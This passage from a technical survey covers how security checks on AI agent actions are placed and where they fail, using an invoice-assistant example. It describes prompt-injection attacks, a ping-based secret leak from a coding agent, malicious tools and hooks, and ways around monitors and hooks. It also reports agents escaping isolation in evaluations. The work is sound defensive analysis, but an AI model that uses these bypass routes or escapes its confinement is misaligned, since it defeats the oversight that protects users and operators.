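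The theorem holds for every release of the tool, including malicious ones, so an update needs no inspection for this property and the inductive step holds automatically. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, but detected it in 5.9–74.5% of runs under the other defences they tested. Calls that needed a single copy took 10–49 milliseconds. The system can't copy a remote server, so it gives each of the server's answers the label of everything that server was ever cleared to receive. The theorem also doesn't restrict which actions a tool can request from a permitted destination, so an updated payment tool could still send the bank a payment that nobody approved.

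## Side effects that the analysis does not see

Many of the analyses above use an effect summary, a declaration of what a tool reads and writes, in place of the tool's code. If the summary was incomplete when the company installed the tool, the guarantee is false from the first call, even if the proof is correct and the tool never changes.

### A log that keeps its public label

Suppose the invoice assistant gets a new tool, make_report, which adds up the week's payments and saves a report for the clerk. The developer declares that the tool reads the ledger and writes the report. To track how people use the tool, the code also adds a line to a usage log, such as "weekly report created, total €48,300". The log is public. Until now it has held only tool names and times, and the company sends it to an outside maintenance firm every Friday.

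After each call, FIDES gives the items in the tool's declared write set W(f) the same label ℓ as the result, and leaves all other labels alone:

τ′(x) = ℓ if x is in W(f), and τ′(x) = τ(x) otherwise.

On Friday the clerk starts a new conversation and asks the assistant to send the log to the firm:

| Step | Label of the report | Label of the log | Contents of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before make_report runs | no report yet | public | Tool names and times |
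| After make_report runs | secret | public | Tool names, times and the ledger total |
| When the assistant sends the log | secret | public | Tool names, times and the ledger total |

The permitted-readers policy allows the message because all its data is labeled public, so a ledger figure leaves the company. The loop checked every call, computed every label by its rules and sent exactly the message it had approved. If the developer had listed the log in W(make_report), the log would have been labeled secret when the tool ran, and the loop would have blocked the message.

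The argument that labels stay sound is an induction over calls. It assumes that before a call no item's label is lower than the labels of the data that influenced it, and shows that the same is true afterwards. That step needs two conditions on the declared read and write sets, where the subscript marks what the tool really does:

R_act(f) ⊆ R(f) and W_act(f) ⊆ W(f).

In the formal model of Costa and colleagues, both conditions hold by definition, because R(f) and W(f) are whatever the tool may read and write. In a deployment, someone has to list those reads and writes. A missing read does as much damage as a missing write. If a tool that suggests payment dates consults a confidential ledger but declares only the public calendar, its answer is labeled public.

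Listing more items in W(f) isn't always safer, because the FIDES rule replaces an item's old label instead of joining the new one to it. Suppose a clean-up tool may write to any file, so its developer lists the ledger in W(f). If a call doesn't change the ledger, and both the call and everything in R(f) are public, the rule still relabels the ledger as public, whatever its old label was. Joining the old and new labels would prevent this, as would adding to R(f) every item that the tool might leave wholly or partly unchanged.

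Rules about the order of actions have the same weakness. *APPA* keeps a log of effects so that a policy can require that an effect has or hasn't already happened in the run. A successful tool call adds only the tool's declared effects to this log. If record_invoice makes a payment without declaring it, the log omits the payment, so the payment doesn't trigger a rule that forbids some action after a payment.

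### Where undeclared effects come from

The usage log is an example of an undeclared write inside a tool. Effects can escape a check on tool calls in at least five other ways:

| Kind of effect | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Undeclared write inside a tool | make_report adds a ledger total to the usage log |
| Disclosure through a query | search_web sends a supplier's name and the sum owed to a search company |
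| Spawned or deferred process | run_python starts a job that continues after the call has returned |
| Direct network use | A tool's own code contacts an outside server |
| Interpretation of model output | The harness saves any file it finds in the model's reply, although the model made no tool call |
| Protocol message other than a tool call | An MCP server asks the assistant's model to answer a question |

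Queries are easy to mistake for harmless reads because they bring data in. Costa and colleagues note that a web search can have publicly observable effects, such as updating a website's analytics. Whether a call only reads can also depend on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tools of 20 MCP servers by how reversible their effects are. An AI model that helped with the ratings classified a tool for finding text in a browser as read-only because it missed an optional argument that saves the result to a file. A database query that begins with SELECT also looks like a read but can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend treating a call as low-risk only if it matches a narrow form known to be safe, not just because it contains no dangerous keywords.

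The other kinds of effect involve channels outside the tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) distinguishes between a process that ends before the tool call returns and one that outlives it. A check on the call can reasonably cover the first, but the second keeps acting with no new check. A call can also hand a job to the machine's scheduler, in which case the program that eventually does the work was never part of the harness. For model output, the paper's example is Aider, a coding assistant that finds edits in the text of the model's reply and applies them. MCP also has messages for fetching documents and prompt templates, and a server can send requests back to the harness, such as for text from the model or input from the user. Any of these messages could carry company data, and a loop that tests only tool calls would miss them.

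One general tool can make the other tools' declarations almost irrelevant. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes a session in which a commercial coding agent listed its own tools and sorted them into ten classes of effect. The shell, which runs arbitrary commands, could by itself produce effects in five of the ten classes, so removing every other tool that declared one of those effects would not have removed the effect. This was a single session and the agent's own classification, but run_python has the same power in the invoice assistant.

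### Fifteen paths and eight places for the check

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and eight places to put the check. For each combination they work out whether the action would cross the check, something else would block it, or it would go through unchecked. In some cases the answer depends on how the company connects the parts. Counting their results by placement gives this table:

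| Placement of the check | Paths always checked | Paths blocked by other means | Depends on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
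| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

A plain gateway checks only calls to remote tool servers. Harness permissions also cover calls to local tool servers, tools that run inside the harness, and processes that end with the call. A check in the kernel misses tools whose effects stay in the harness's memory. These effects are not consequential in themselves, but they could matter if that memory held the list of approvals.

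No placement above the kernel checks any of these five paths:

- file and network operations that the harness process performs directly;
- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on;
- jobs given to a scheduler or another background service;
- processes that outlive the call that started them;
- requests from a tool server back to the harness.

A control in the kernel covers four of the five paths, and whether it covers the fifth, the scheduler, depends on which kernel operations it watches. Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues give a coding agent's built-in edit tool as an example of a direct operation, although a permission prompt can check the call to that tool before the tool touches a file. The row for permissions with a gateway also looks too pessimistic, because it counts as missed two paths that a gateway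 alone may check, depending on the deployment.

The check on a path may still make a bad decision. The kernel has access to file names and network addresses but not to which supplier a payment is for. The paths also end at the tool server, so guardscope would count a call to record_invoice as checked even if the tool secretly made a payment.

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed script of 15 actions under each placement, without a language model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With harness permissions and a gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or read credentials. ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and refusing one. It missed the eighth, a direct network message, and all seven tool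 calls, because it had no check attached to the kernel operations involved.

A kernel position could thus cover 13 paths, but the tested product covered much less. Since the two setups missed different actions, using both should have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But the 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and nobody has proved that it is complete.

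### A withdrawn claim of full mediation

Counting paths is difficult even for the author of a system. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an operating system that he wrote. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel offers them. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated 100% of 123 paths. For the revised version of July 2026, Son rebuilt the test program that lists the paths, found 59 of them, and withdrew the claim:

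| Route to the system | Paths | Checked | Read-only | Touches nothing governed | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The six unchecked system calls store data, fetch data or pass messages, and Son plans to put them behind the gateway later. A buyer can learn very little from the percentage of paths checked without a list of the paths counted. In the table, the gateway checks 43 of 59 paths (73%), or 43 of 49 (88%) without the ten that Son considers harmless. If the six system calls are also left out, it checks all 43 that remain (100%).

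For each MCP tool in the recount, the test program made a trial request and confirmed that the gateway gave a verdict. This doesn't show what the tool does once the gateway has allowed the call. The count covers only paths on which the caller waits for the result. Son excludes kernel flaws, hardware attacks and timing leaks, and assumes that the sandbox isolates agents correctly. The verdicts can also be wrong, since they depend partly on a language model. On a benchmark of 101 requests, the gateway allowed seven of the 37 dangerous ones.

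For others to be able to check a coverage claim, it has to state:

- the boundary and software version that the count covers, such as calls leaving the sandbox of one release;
- every path found, and how the search for paths worked;
- for each path, whether the check sees the action, something else blocks it or nothing does, with a reason for each exemption;
- which results come from running the system and which from reading its design;
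- what has to work correctly outside the boundary.

Exemptions need careful justification. Son exempts read-only functions that return information about the system, which is plausible. The same exemption would be wrong for search_web, because the query itself discloses information.

### Declarations that disagree with the code

For many tools, the only effect summary a company has is the server's own declaration. MCP lets servers attach four optional hints to a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as marking the tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach services outside the server's control. The guide adds that the host, the application that runs the agent, may approve read-only tools without asking the user. In such a host, a tool falsely marked as read-only runs without the user's approval.

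Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry that they could reach over the internet. They found no hints on 26.0% of the tools, or 47.2% after excluding a single publisher that used a uniform template and supplied 45% of all the tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. The servers divided cleanly, with 72 annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools used annotations. A missing hint is less dangerous than a false one, because a host that follows MCP's cautious default still asks for approval, though it may ask too often.

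A wrong hint is worse, and finding one requires reading the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 server repositories from the official registry and had language models classify tools by what the code does. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools neither ask for confirmation nor carry a destructive hint (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%). Of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default, and a destructive hint made no difference in 39.

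Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless a tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive. Calls to destructive tools would still go through without approval in 5.4% of the combinations of host and tool, because those tools declare themselves safe. The figure rises to at least 10.6% with the destructive tools that the automatic search missed. The rule would also be tiresome, because users would have to approve 82.4% of combinations, up from 19.9%, in a comparison group of tools that looked destructive but weren't. Two human annotators agreed with most of the classifications, but judged a few of the actions classified as destructive to be reversible or harmless.

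Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared code with the full description of each tool. Let Φ stand for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

The failure in the usage-log case is an instance of the second condition. The paper illustrates this condition with a weather tool that gives the forecast but also saves the city to a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. In one real case, a tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

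The detector, DCIChecker, follows each tool's code through up to three levels of helper functions and uses a language model to compare the code with the tool's description. It flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool. Most of the faults were wrong or exaggerated claims about what the tool does. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 2.5% of all tools.

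The true number is probably higher. Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker found 97% of the inconsistent tools in a hand-labelled sample, but half of the tools in that sample were ones it had flagged. Among 200 tools that it had passed, people found five inconsistent ones. It passed about 15,100 tools, so at the same rate it would have missed nearly 380 and found closer to 83% of the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases. The people who labelled the sample would also have missed effects hidden more than three levels deep, or inside a remote service, if they looked only at the same code as DCIChecker.

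People can know what a tool does and still disagree about how much it matters, so a rating that differs from a tool's annotation doesn't always mean the annotation is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compared MCP hints with their own ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, the hints would have let a call through where the rating required approval, and for 41, the hints would have required approval where the rating let the call through. But the ratings are drafts, and a reviewer who went through 148 of them with an AI model's help agreed with only 75.

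### Testing an effect summary

Running a tool is an obvious way to find out what it does. Write Eff(f, s, a) for the effects of calling tool f with arguments a when the world is in state s, and Σ(f) for the summary. As with the summaries of library functions, it is sound if it leaves nothing out:

Eff(f, s, a) ⊆ Σ(f) for every s and every a.

A single run with an effect outside Σ(f) refutes the summary, but clean runs, however many, cannot establish it unless they cover every relevant state and argument. For example, the tool might write to the usage log only at the end of a quarter, or only for sums above €10,000.

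Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, inferred the effects of the 128 functions in a benchmark's simulated services, which include a file system, a messaging service and a travel agency, by comparing the recorded state before and after each call. They declared a function a write if any successful call changed the state, and a read otherwise. They used 5,188 recorded runs and 2,041 successful test calls, and describe their test results as evidence, not proof. They declared one weather function a read because the state never changed, although all 82 calls to it returned an error.

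The comparison also finds changes only in the state that it records. Kovalenko and Redchych deliberately left out a few items, including a price that one travel-service function stores when it looks up a fare and another uses when it books the flight. That was reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but in a label system the same omission would recreate the usage-log problem, because one tool would write data that another reads with no label to connect them.

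*Contract2Tool* (2026) learns what each tool requires and produces from documentation and changes in state. It aims to offer an agent the right tool at each step, and its experiments used only successful runs. A summary learned only from such runs would miss a payment made by a tool that then reports an error.

Tests are better at exposing wrong summaries than at confirming correct ones. Waghmare and Sufi had rated a tool that commits changes to a Git repository as fully reversible, because Git documents a way to undo a commit. When they tried the tool during an unfinished merge, the undo didn't restore the whole earlier state, so the unconditional rating was wrong. All 738 checks of their classification rules passed, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program applies the rules as written and can't establish that the rules describe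 the tools correctly.

If a side effect never appears in n independent test runs, we can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of such runs, so 300 runs without the effect give a bound of about 1%. This bound holds only for runs drawn in the same way as the tests. It does not cover an attacker, who can choose arguments to trigger the rare case.

The effects seen in tests are therefore a lower bound on what the tool can do, while a proof needs an upper bound:

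observed effects ⊆ possible effects ⊆ upper bound.

An upper bound on a tool's effects can come from a sound analysis of its code or from confinement that makes other effects impossible. If the tests produce every effect in the upper bound, the summary is exact. If they produce fewer, the proof must still use the upper bound, even if that causes some unnecessary refusals.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes building summaries, which it calls effect contracts, from a combination of program analysis, trial runs in a sandbox, tracking of outgoing data and the developer's own description. The contract would mark uncertain effects, and comparing versions would reveal new effects. In a proof, an uncertain effect has to count as one the tool may have. The company could correct the summary of make_report by reading the code and finding the line that writes to the log. It can't read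 the code of the remote accounting service, so its upper bound for record_invoice is still everything the provider's access rights allow.

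## Placing the check at the operating system or the resource

Confinement limits what a tool can affect, even if nobody has read its code. If the whole invoice assistant runs inside an isolated machine with only a few exits, the company can put the check at those exits. A payment then goes through the same check whether it comes from pay_invoice, a script in run_python or an undeclared line in make_report. Coverage no longer depends on what the tools declare, but the isolation layer must have no other exits.

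*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares confinement with scanning the source code for tools that skip the check. A scanner finds direct calls to known functions but misses calls made through dynamic dispatch or inside third-party libraries. Under confinement, the kernel refuses any network connection that doesn't lead to the check. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, instead of acting unchecked. This restriction covers only the network, so files, shared memory and messages between processes need their own restrictions.

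### A monitor around the whole agent

*Kairos* describes a monitor that works with an unmodified agent. The harness, the tools and any code the model writes all run in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: a shared folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives tasks and receives answers. The monitor runs on the host machine and records each operation on these channels as an event

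e = (channel, direction, operation, object, content).

A tool call and a generated script that send the same request produce the same event. Kairos offers three guarantees, which together it calls confinement:

- every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor;
- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
- an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

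The guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. They follow almost directly from the construction, so the hard part is making sure the assumptions hold. The host and the monitor must work correctly, the company that hosts the model must not collude with the attacker, and the three channels must be the only ones.

That last assumption is easy to get wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code that used ping, a command for testing whether a computer responds. Claude Code allowed ping without approval. The agent followed an injected instruction to read secrets such as API keys and put them in the address to ping. Looking up that address sent the secrets to the attacker's server. An isolation layer that forwards address lookups unchecked can leak data in the same way, which its designers may not have considered.

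The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. How it holds a deferred effect depends on the kind of operation:

| Operation | What happens when the monitor defers it |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the shared folder | The change goes into a copy that only the agent can read |
| A request that changes something elsewhere | The request waits at the boundary, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply |
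| A request whose answer the agent needs | Kairos has to decide before sending it |

In the main example, a coding agent follows an online guide and tries to install a hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. Many projects use hooks, so refusing the file would often block legitimate work. The monitor instead puts the hook in a copy of the folder and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, which the policy forbids. Kairos discards the hook on this evidence, so it never reaches the real folder.

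Once the monitor defers an effect, it also holds the effects that follow, because they may depend on one that it later refuses. It later resolves the group together, applying the changes it accepts and discarding the rest. It can't remove a refused action from the agent's conversation, so it notifies the agent that the action didn't take place.

The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties allowed to receive it. The monitor releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient, match values from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. Everything else goes to a decision oracle, which can't overturn a refusal. The oracle can be a language model, a person or another policy engine.

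For the invoice assistant, a natural policy would name the supplier register as a trusted source and the bank as a permitted recipient. The monitor could then release a payment to any registered supplier, even if an injected email had requested the payment and the clerk had never seen it. But Kairos defers any request addressed to a party that the policy doesn't name. The company could leave the bank out of the policy and make the clerk the oracle, so each payment waits at the boundary for her decision. She would also have to approve harmless requests to the bank, such as balance checks.

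*Kairos* reports these results with a language model as the oracle:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, where the attacker adapts | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

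When the team refused every deferred effect on AgentDojo instead of consulting the oracle, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when it was not under attack. The security therefore came from the policy, while the oracle let the agent complete tasks that refusing every deferred effect would have blocked. On AgentDyn, Kairos reduced the share of tasks completed during attacks from 55.5% to 37.1%, largely because later steps needed the real results of effects that the monitor was holding.

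These figures don't test confinement, because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, with no virtual machine boundary to cross. An adapter turned each simulated call into an event that included the tool's name and arguments, which the real boundary would not receive. The oracle may well do worse when it receives only file operations and web requests. In speed tests, the real channels added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per web request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

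### Checking each system call

*AgentBouncer* places the check inside the environment where the tools run. A Linux feature called seccomp makes the kernel pause system calls that concern files, the network, processes or starting programs, and pass them to AgentBouncer for a decision. In one test, a malicious tool called validate_patch checks a code change as advertised, then tries to delete a system file that stores group passwords. The tool call and its output both look harmless. AgentBouncer refuses only the deletion, and the agent finishes its task.

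AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, watches similar events and kills the process if a language model judges one unsafe. In the same test, it recognised the deletion as an attack too late to save the file. In 24 of the 340 attacks tested, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process.

AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, and all but eight came from 60 fixed rules or from its cache. For the rest, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary an operation appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. The attacks came through injected prompts, malicious tools, planted scripts and poisoned code repositories:

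| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Software tasks solved without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0.00% | 8.24% |

The last row shows the same pattern as the Kairos results. Fixed rules alone stopped every attack, but they also stopped the agent from editing the code it was supposed to repair. AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%.

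In most of the 36 successful attacks, the operation reached the check and the check wrongly allowed it, as when an agent read a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. *AgentBouncer* therefore offers no formal guarantee about what the check allows.

Its coverage is also narrower than Kairos's. It trusts the harness and checks only what happens while a tool runs. It also allows all connections within the same machine, on the grounds that they can't leave it. If the company ran a separate program there that forwarded payments to the bank, a script could send a payment request to that program without going through the check.

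### What a system call leaves out

A check at this level has access to an agent's operations but not their purpose. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring agents from the operating system, calls this disconnect between intention and operation the *semantic gap*. For example, opening the supplier register produces the same system call whether the payment request came from the clerk or from a hostile email.

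Suppose the assistant makes two payments. The clerk has approved one, €1,200 to the paper supplier. The other comes from a script and sends €9,800 to an account number from a hostile email.

| Information | Approved payment | Payment from the hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The bank's address, port 443 | The bank's address, port 443 |
| Content passed to the kernel | Encrypted bytes | Encrypted bytes |
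| Content after decryption | €1,200 and a registered account | €9,800 and an unknown account |
| Clerk's approval | Not in the request | Not in the request |

The program that makes the payment encrypts the request in its own memory before asking the kernel to send it. A kernel rule can therefore block or allow the bank's address, but it can't allow one payment and block the other.

Kairos and AgentBouncer therefore send web traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again for the real destination. The programs inside have to accept the proxy's certificate as if it were the bank's. The proxy can then read the account number, compare it with the register and refuse the second payment. It still couldn't refuse an unapproved €9,800 payment to a registered supplier unless it got the clerk's decision from somewhere else. For connections that don't carry web requests,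 AgentBouncer's language model gets only the host and port.

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, measured how much of a policy can still be applied at a network proxy. He built a system that can apply the same policy inside the agent, in front of an MCP server, in a coding agent's hook or at a proxy, and ran generated test cases through all four. The proxy could handle 831 of the 859 cases about where a request goes, but only eight of the 336 about whom the agent acts for, because a web request has no standard place to record the chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

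The check may not see file contents either. AgentBouncer's language model gets the name of a file that a program wants to write, but not the text to be written. Five of 20 attempts to plant malicious code in a shell's start-up file succeeded, because adding a line to that file is often legitimate. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules that developers of 64 popular projects had written for their coding agents. Operating system events were enough to check 45% of the rules. Another 38% required reading file contents, and 17% concerned things like reasoning or writing style.

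Labels are also harder to track from outside the agent. Kairos doesn't follow data through the agent, so it compares outgoing values with values that went in earlier. If a script writes the ledger total of €48,300 in words, nothing matches, and the message may go out labelled as public. *Kairos* excludes such deliberate disguises from its claims about authorisation, though confinement still holds. Giving the message the join of the labels on everything the agent has read would catch it, but the same rule would hold up nearly every later effect.

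*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command on a temporary copy of the files and records its system calls. It recovers some of the meaning of those calls by assuming the worst about data flow. If a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether assumes that data went from the first file to the second. It applies the changes only if the policy permits every inferred flow. On two coding benchmarks, it blocked every attack that its traces could capture and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It does not cover attacks that break no data-flow rule, which could include an unapproved payment to a registered supplier.

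In ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, an agent translates a rule such as "run the tests before committing" into a condition on specific programs, which the kernel then enforces. In replayed coding sessions, ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, whereas three defences that check tool calls, including FIDES, detected 34–40%. Most of the difference came from violations hidden in scripts. ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by 1.9–8.4%. But a condition that names the program git does not apply to another program that makes the same commit, so an attacker who can run code can bypass it.

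### Permits that the resource checks

The company can also put the check where the payment happens. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call the last component before an effect the *finality sink*, and their sinks act only on a valid signed permit. Banks don't check their customers' internal permits, so the invoice assistant would need a small payment service that alone holds the bank credentials. A payment would go through four steps:

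1. A trusted issuer signs a grant for the clerk's task, stating which operations it covers and within what limits.
2. Each component that handles the request signs a receipt linking what it received to what it passed on. If one of them replaces "paper supplier" with an account number, a trusted directory must have signed that replacement.
3. A verifier checks the whole chain and signs a permit for one exact payment.
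4. The payment service compares the permit with the payment, confirms that nobody has used or revoked the permit, and pays.

A script that calls the payment service directly has no permit, so the service rejects the call regardless of how the script was written or which tool started it.

Zheng and Yang prove that, under seven conditions, every effect has a valid chain of authorisation, even if an attacker controls the model. One condition is that every path to a protected effect goes through a sink that requires a permit, so the theorem assumes complete mediation and does not prove it. They also show that if any reachable path to a kind of effect avoids the sinks, the property fails for that kind of effect, however well the permits work elsewhere.

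In a control case, Zheng and Yang gave the simulated system a second route that reached the outside world directly. With mediation switched off, a harmful action on that route took effect at once, although every signature check on the normal route still worked. Across the whole test suite, switching off mediation let 24 of 128 types of attack succeed, while none of 2,560 attacks succeeded with all protections on.

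The attacks were scripted variations on 32 faults that Zheng and Yang had chosen, and no language model was involved. The zero therefore shows that the program enforces its own rules on those cases. Zheng and Yang have not proved that the Python code matches the formal model. Checking a chain took about 4 milliseconds, and the complete process took about 7, excluding network delays.

Protecting pay_invoice is therefore not enough. Zheng and Yang treat two actions as equivalent if they have the same effects,

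a ≡ a′ exactly when Effects(a) = Effects(a′),

and require a sink for every member of the class. The company would have to look for every way to make a payment, including the bank's website, a standing order, a recovery script, and the accounting service if that service can pay invoices itself. For disclosures the list is longer, since an email, a web search and a message to another agent can all carry the same ledger figure.

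*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs such a list with tests of the routes that should be closed. For example, an attempt to access a file directly, without going through the check, must fail. The paper's guarantee does not cover any route that a deployment leaves open.

Keeping credentials away from the agent blocks many ways around the policy check at once. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), passwords and keys exist only on a gateway. The agent writes a placeholder, and the gateway inserts the real secret after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to log in with. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) extends this to accounts and services that an agent obtains during a task. The agent receives a handle that works only through a broker, and each later effect uses up a single-use permit.

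### Combining the layers

The invoice assistant could combine several of these layers. The virtual machine would block every route to the bank except the payment service. The harness would track where the account number came from and obtain the clerk's approval. A permit would carry the result to the payment service, which has no other record of what the clerk approved.

Each layer adds something to the trusted computing base:

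| Layer | What it contributes | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine and monitor | Coverage and gating for everything inside | The host, the isolation software, the monitor, and the list of exits |
| System-call check | Refusal of single operations inside a tool | The kernel, the installed system programs, the harness, and whatever makes the decisions |
| Harness | Labels, the clerk's request and her approval | The loop's code, the first labels and the policy for each tool |
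| Permits at the payment service | A link from the approval to the payment | The signing keys, the verifier, the record of used permits, and every other service that can pay |

The part of the harness that keeps labels and requests permits has to run outside the virtual machine, or in a separate one, so that generated scripts can't change a label or ask for a permit in the clerk's name.

*AgentKernel* (2026) links the layers with a list of permitted system calls instead of a permit. Before a tool starts, one component works out the list from the task, the origin of the inputs and the tool's declared needs. The kernel enforces the list on the tool and every process it starts. This can keep a report generator off the network, but the list for pay_invoice has to allow a connection to the bank, and the same connection can carry a wrong payment.

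An agent system can have two checks and still let an action through when only one approves it. In the system tested in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), tools run in a container with no outside network access. If a separate guard approves a web request, the harness sends it from outside the container. The container still stops tools from reaching the network directly, but nothing else blocks a request that the guard approves by mistake.

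Independent checks help when one of them fails to run. Shaw found that the hook for coding agents skipped the policy check when an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ or more. By default, the hook then left the call to the coding agent's own permission system, so an agent could avoid the policy by adding one large number. The network proxy refused the same calls.

The isolation layer can fail, and then every guarantee built on it fails too. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The invoice assistant could escape in a similar way through a log server or a store of software packages that its virtual machine shares with the rest of the company.

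## From an approved call to the effect that happens

A payment can pass every check and still go wrong if something changes before the money leaves. Security engineers call this interval the gap between the time of check and the time of use. Agents tend to have a long one, because the model may plan, call other tools or wait for a person in between. Suppose the clerk approves €1,200 to the paper supplier at 10:00 and the payment goes out at 10:20. At least four things may differ by then:

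| What differs | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| The arguments | The call now asks for €9,800 |
| The object behind a name | Someone has edited the register, so "paper supplier" leads to another account |
| The permission | The clerk has withdrawn her approval |
| The number of executions | The harness retries after a lost reply and pays twice |

The binding condition fails if any of these differences lets through an effect that the check didn't allow.

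One early response was to shorten the time between a check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looks for pairs of tools in which the second relies on something the first has checked, and replaces each pair with a fused tool that does both in one step. GPT-4o picks the pairs from the tools' descriptions, so any pair it misses remains two separate steps.

### Approvals that cover too little or last too long

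In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, each permitted to read reports in one folder. After a file path passed validation, its target changed to a private file outside the folder, and all four agents read that file. In a separate test, all four refused paths that led outside the folder from the start. The team had written some of the checks itself, so the results describe these set-ups and not everything the frameworks can do.

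Released products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed, in which an action went beyond what someone had approved. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the product did more than the approval named, or something else. In one of these, the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. In another, permission for a file transfer on one machine also worked on a different machine. In the other five advisories, the approval still applied after something had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

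Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are. A second check just before the action can catch the five, but catching the 12 also requires an approval that records exactly what it covers.

### Checking at the moment of commitment

Saltzer and Schroeder required systems to update any remembered result of a check when authority changes. Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorization* instead reads the authority again at the commit, the last moment at which the system can withhold the effect. It needs up to five kinds of evidence:

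| Evidence | For the €1,200 payment | Test at the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The clerk's approval | It is still in force and names this payment |
| Premises | The version of the register entry when she approved | The entry still has that version |
| Dependencies | A search for duplicate invoices | The search has finished |
| Binding | The operation, the target and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the request | The request about to run matches |
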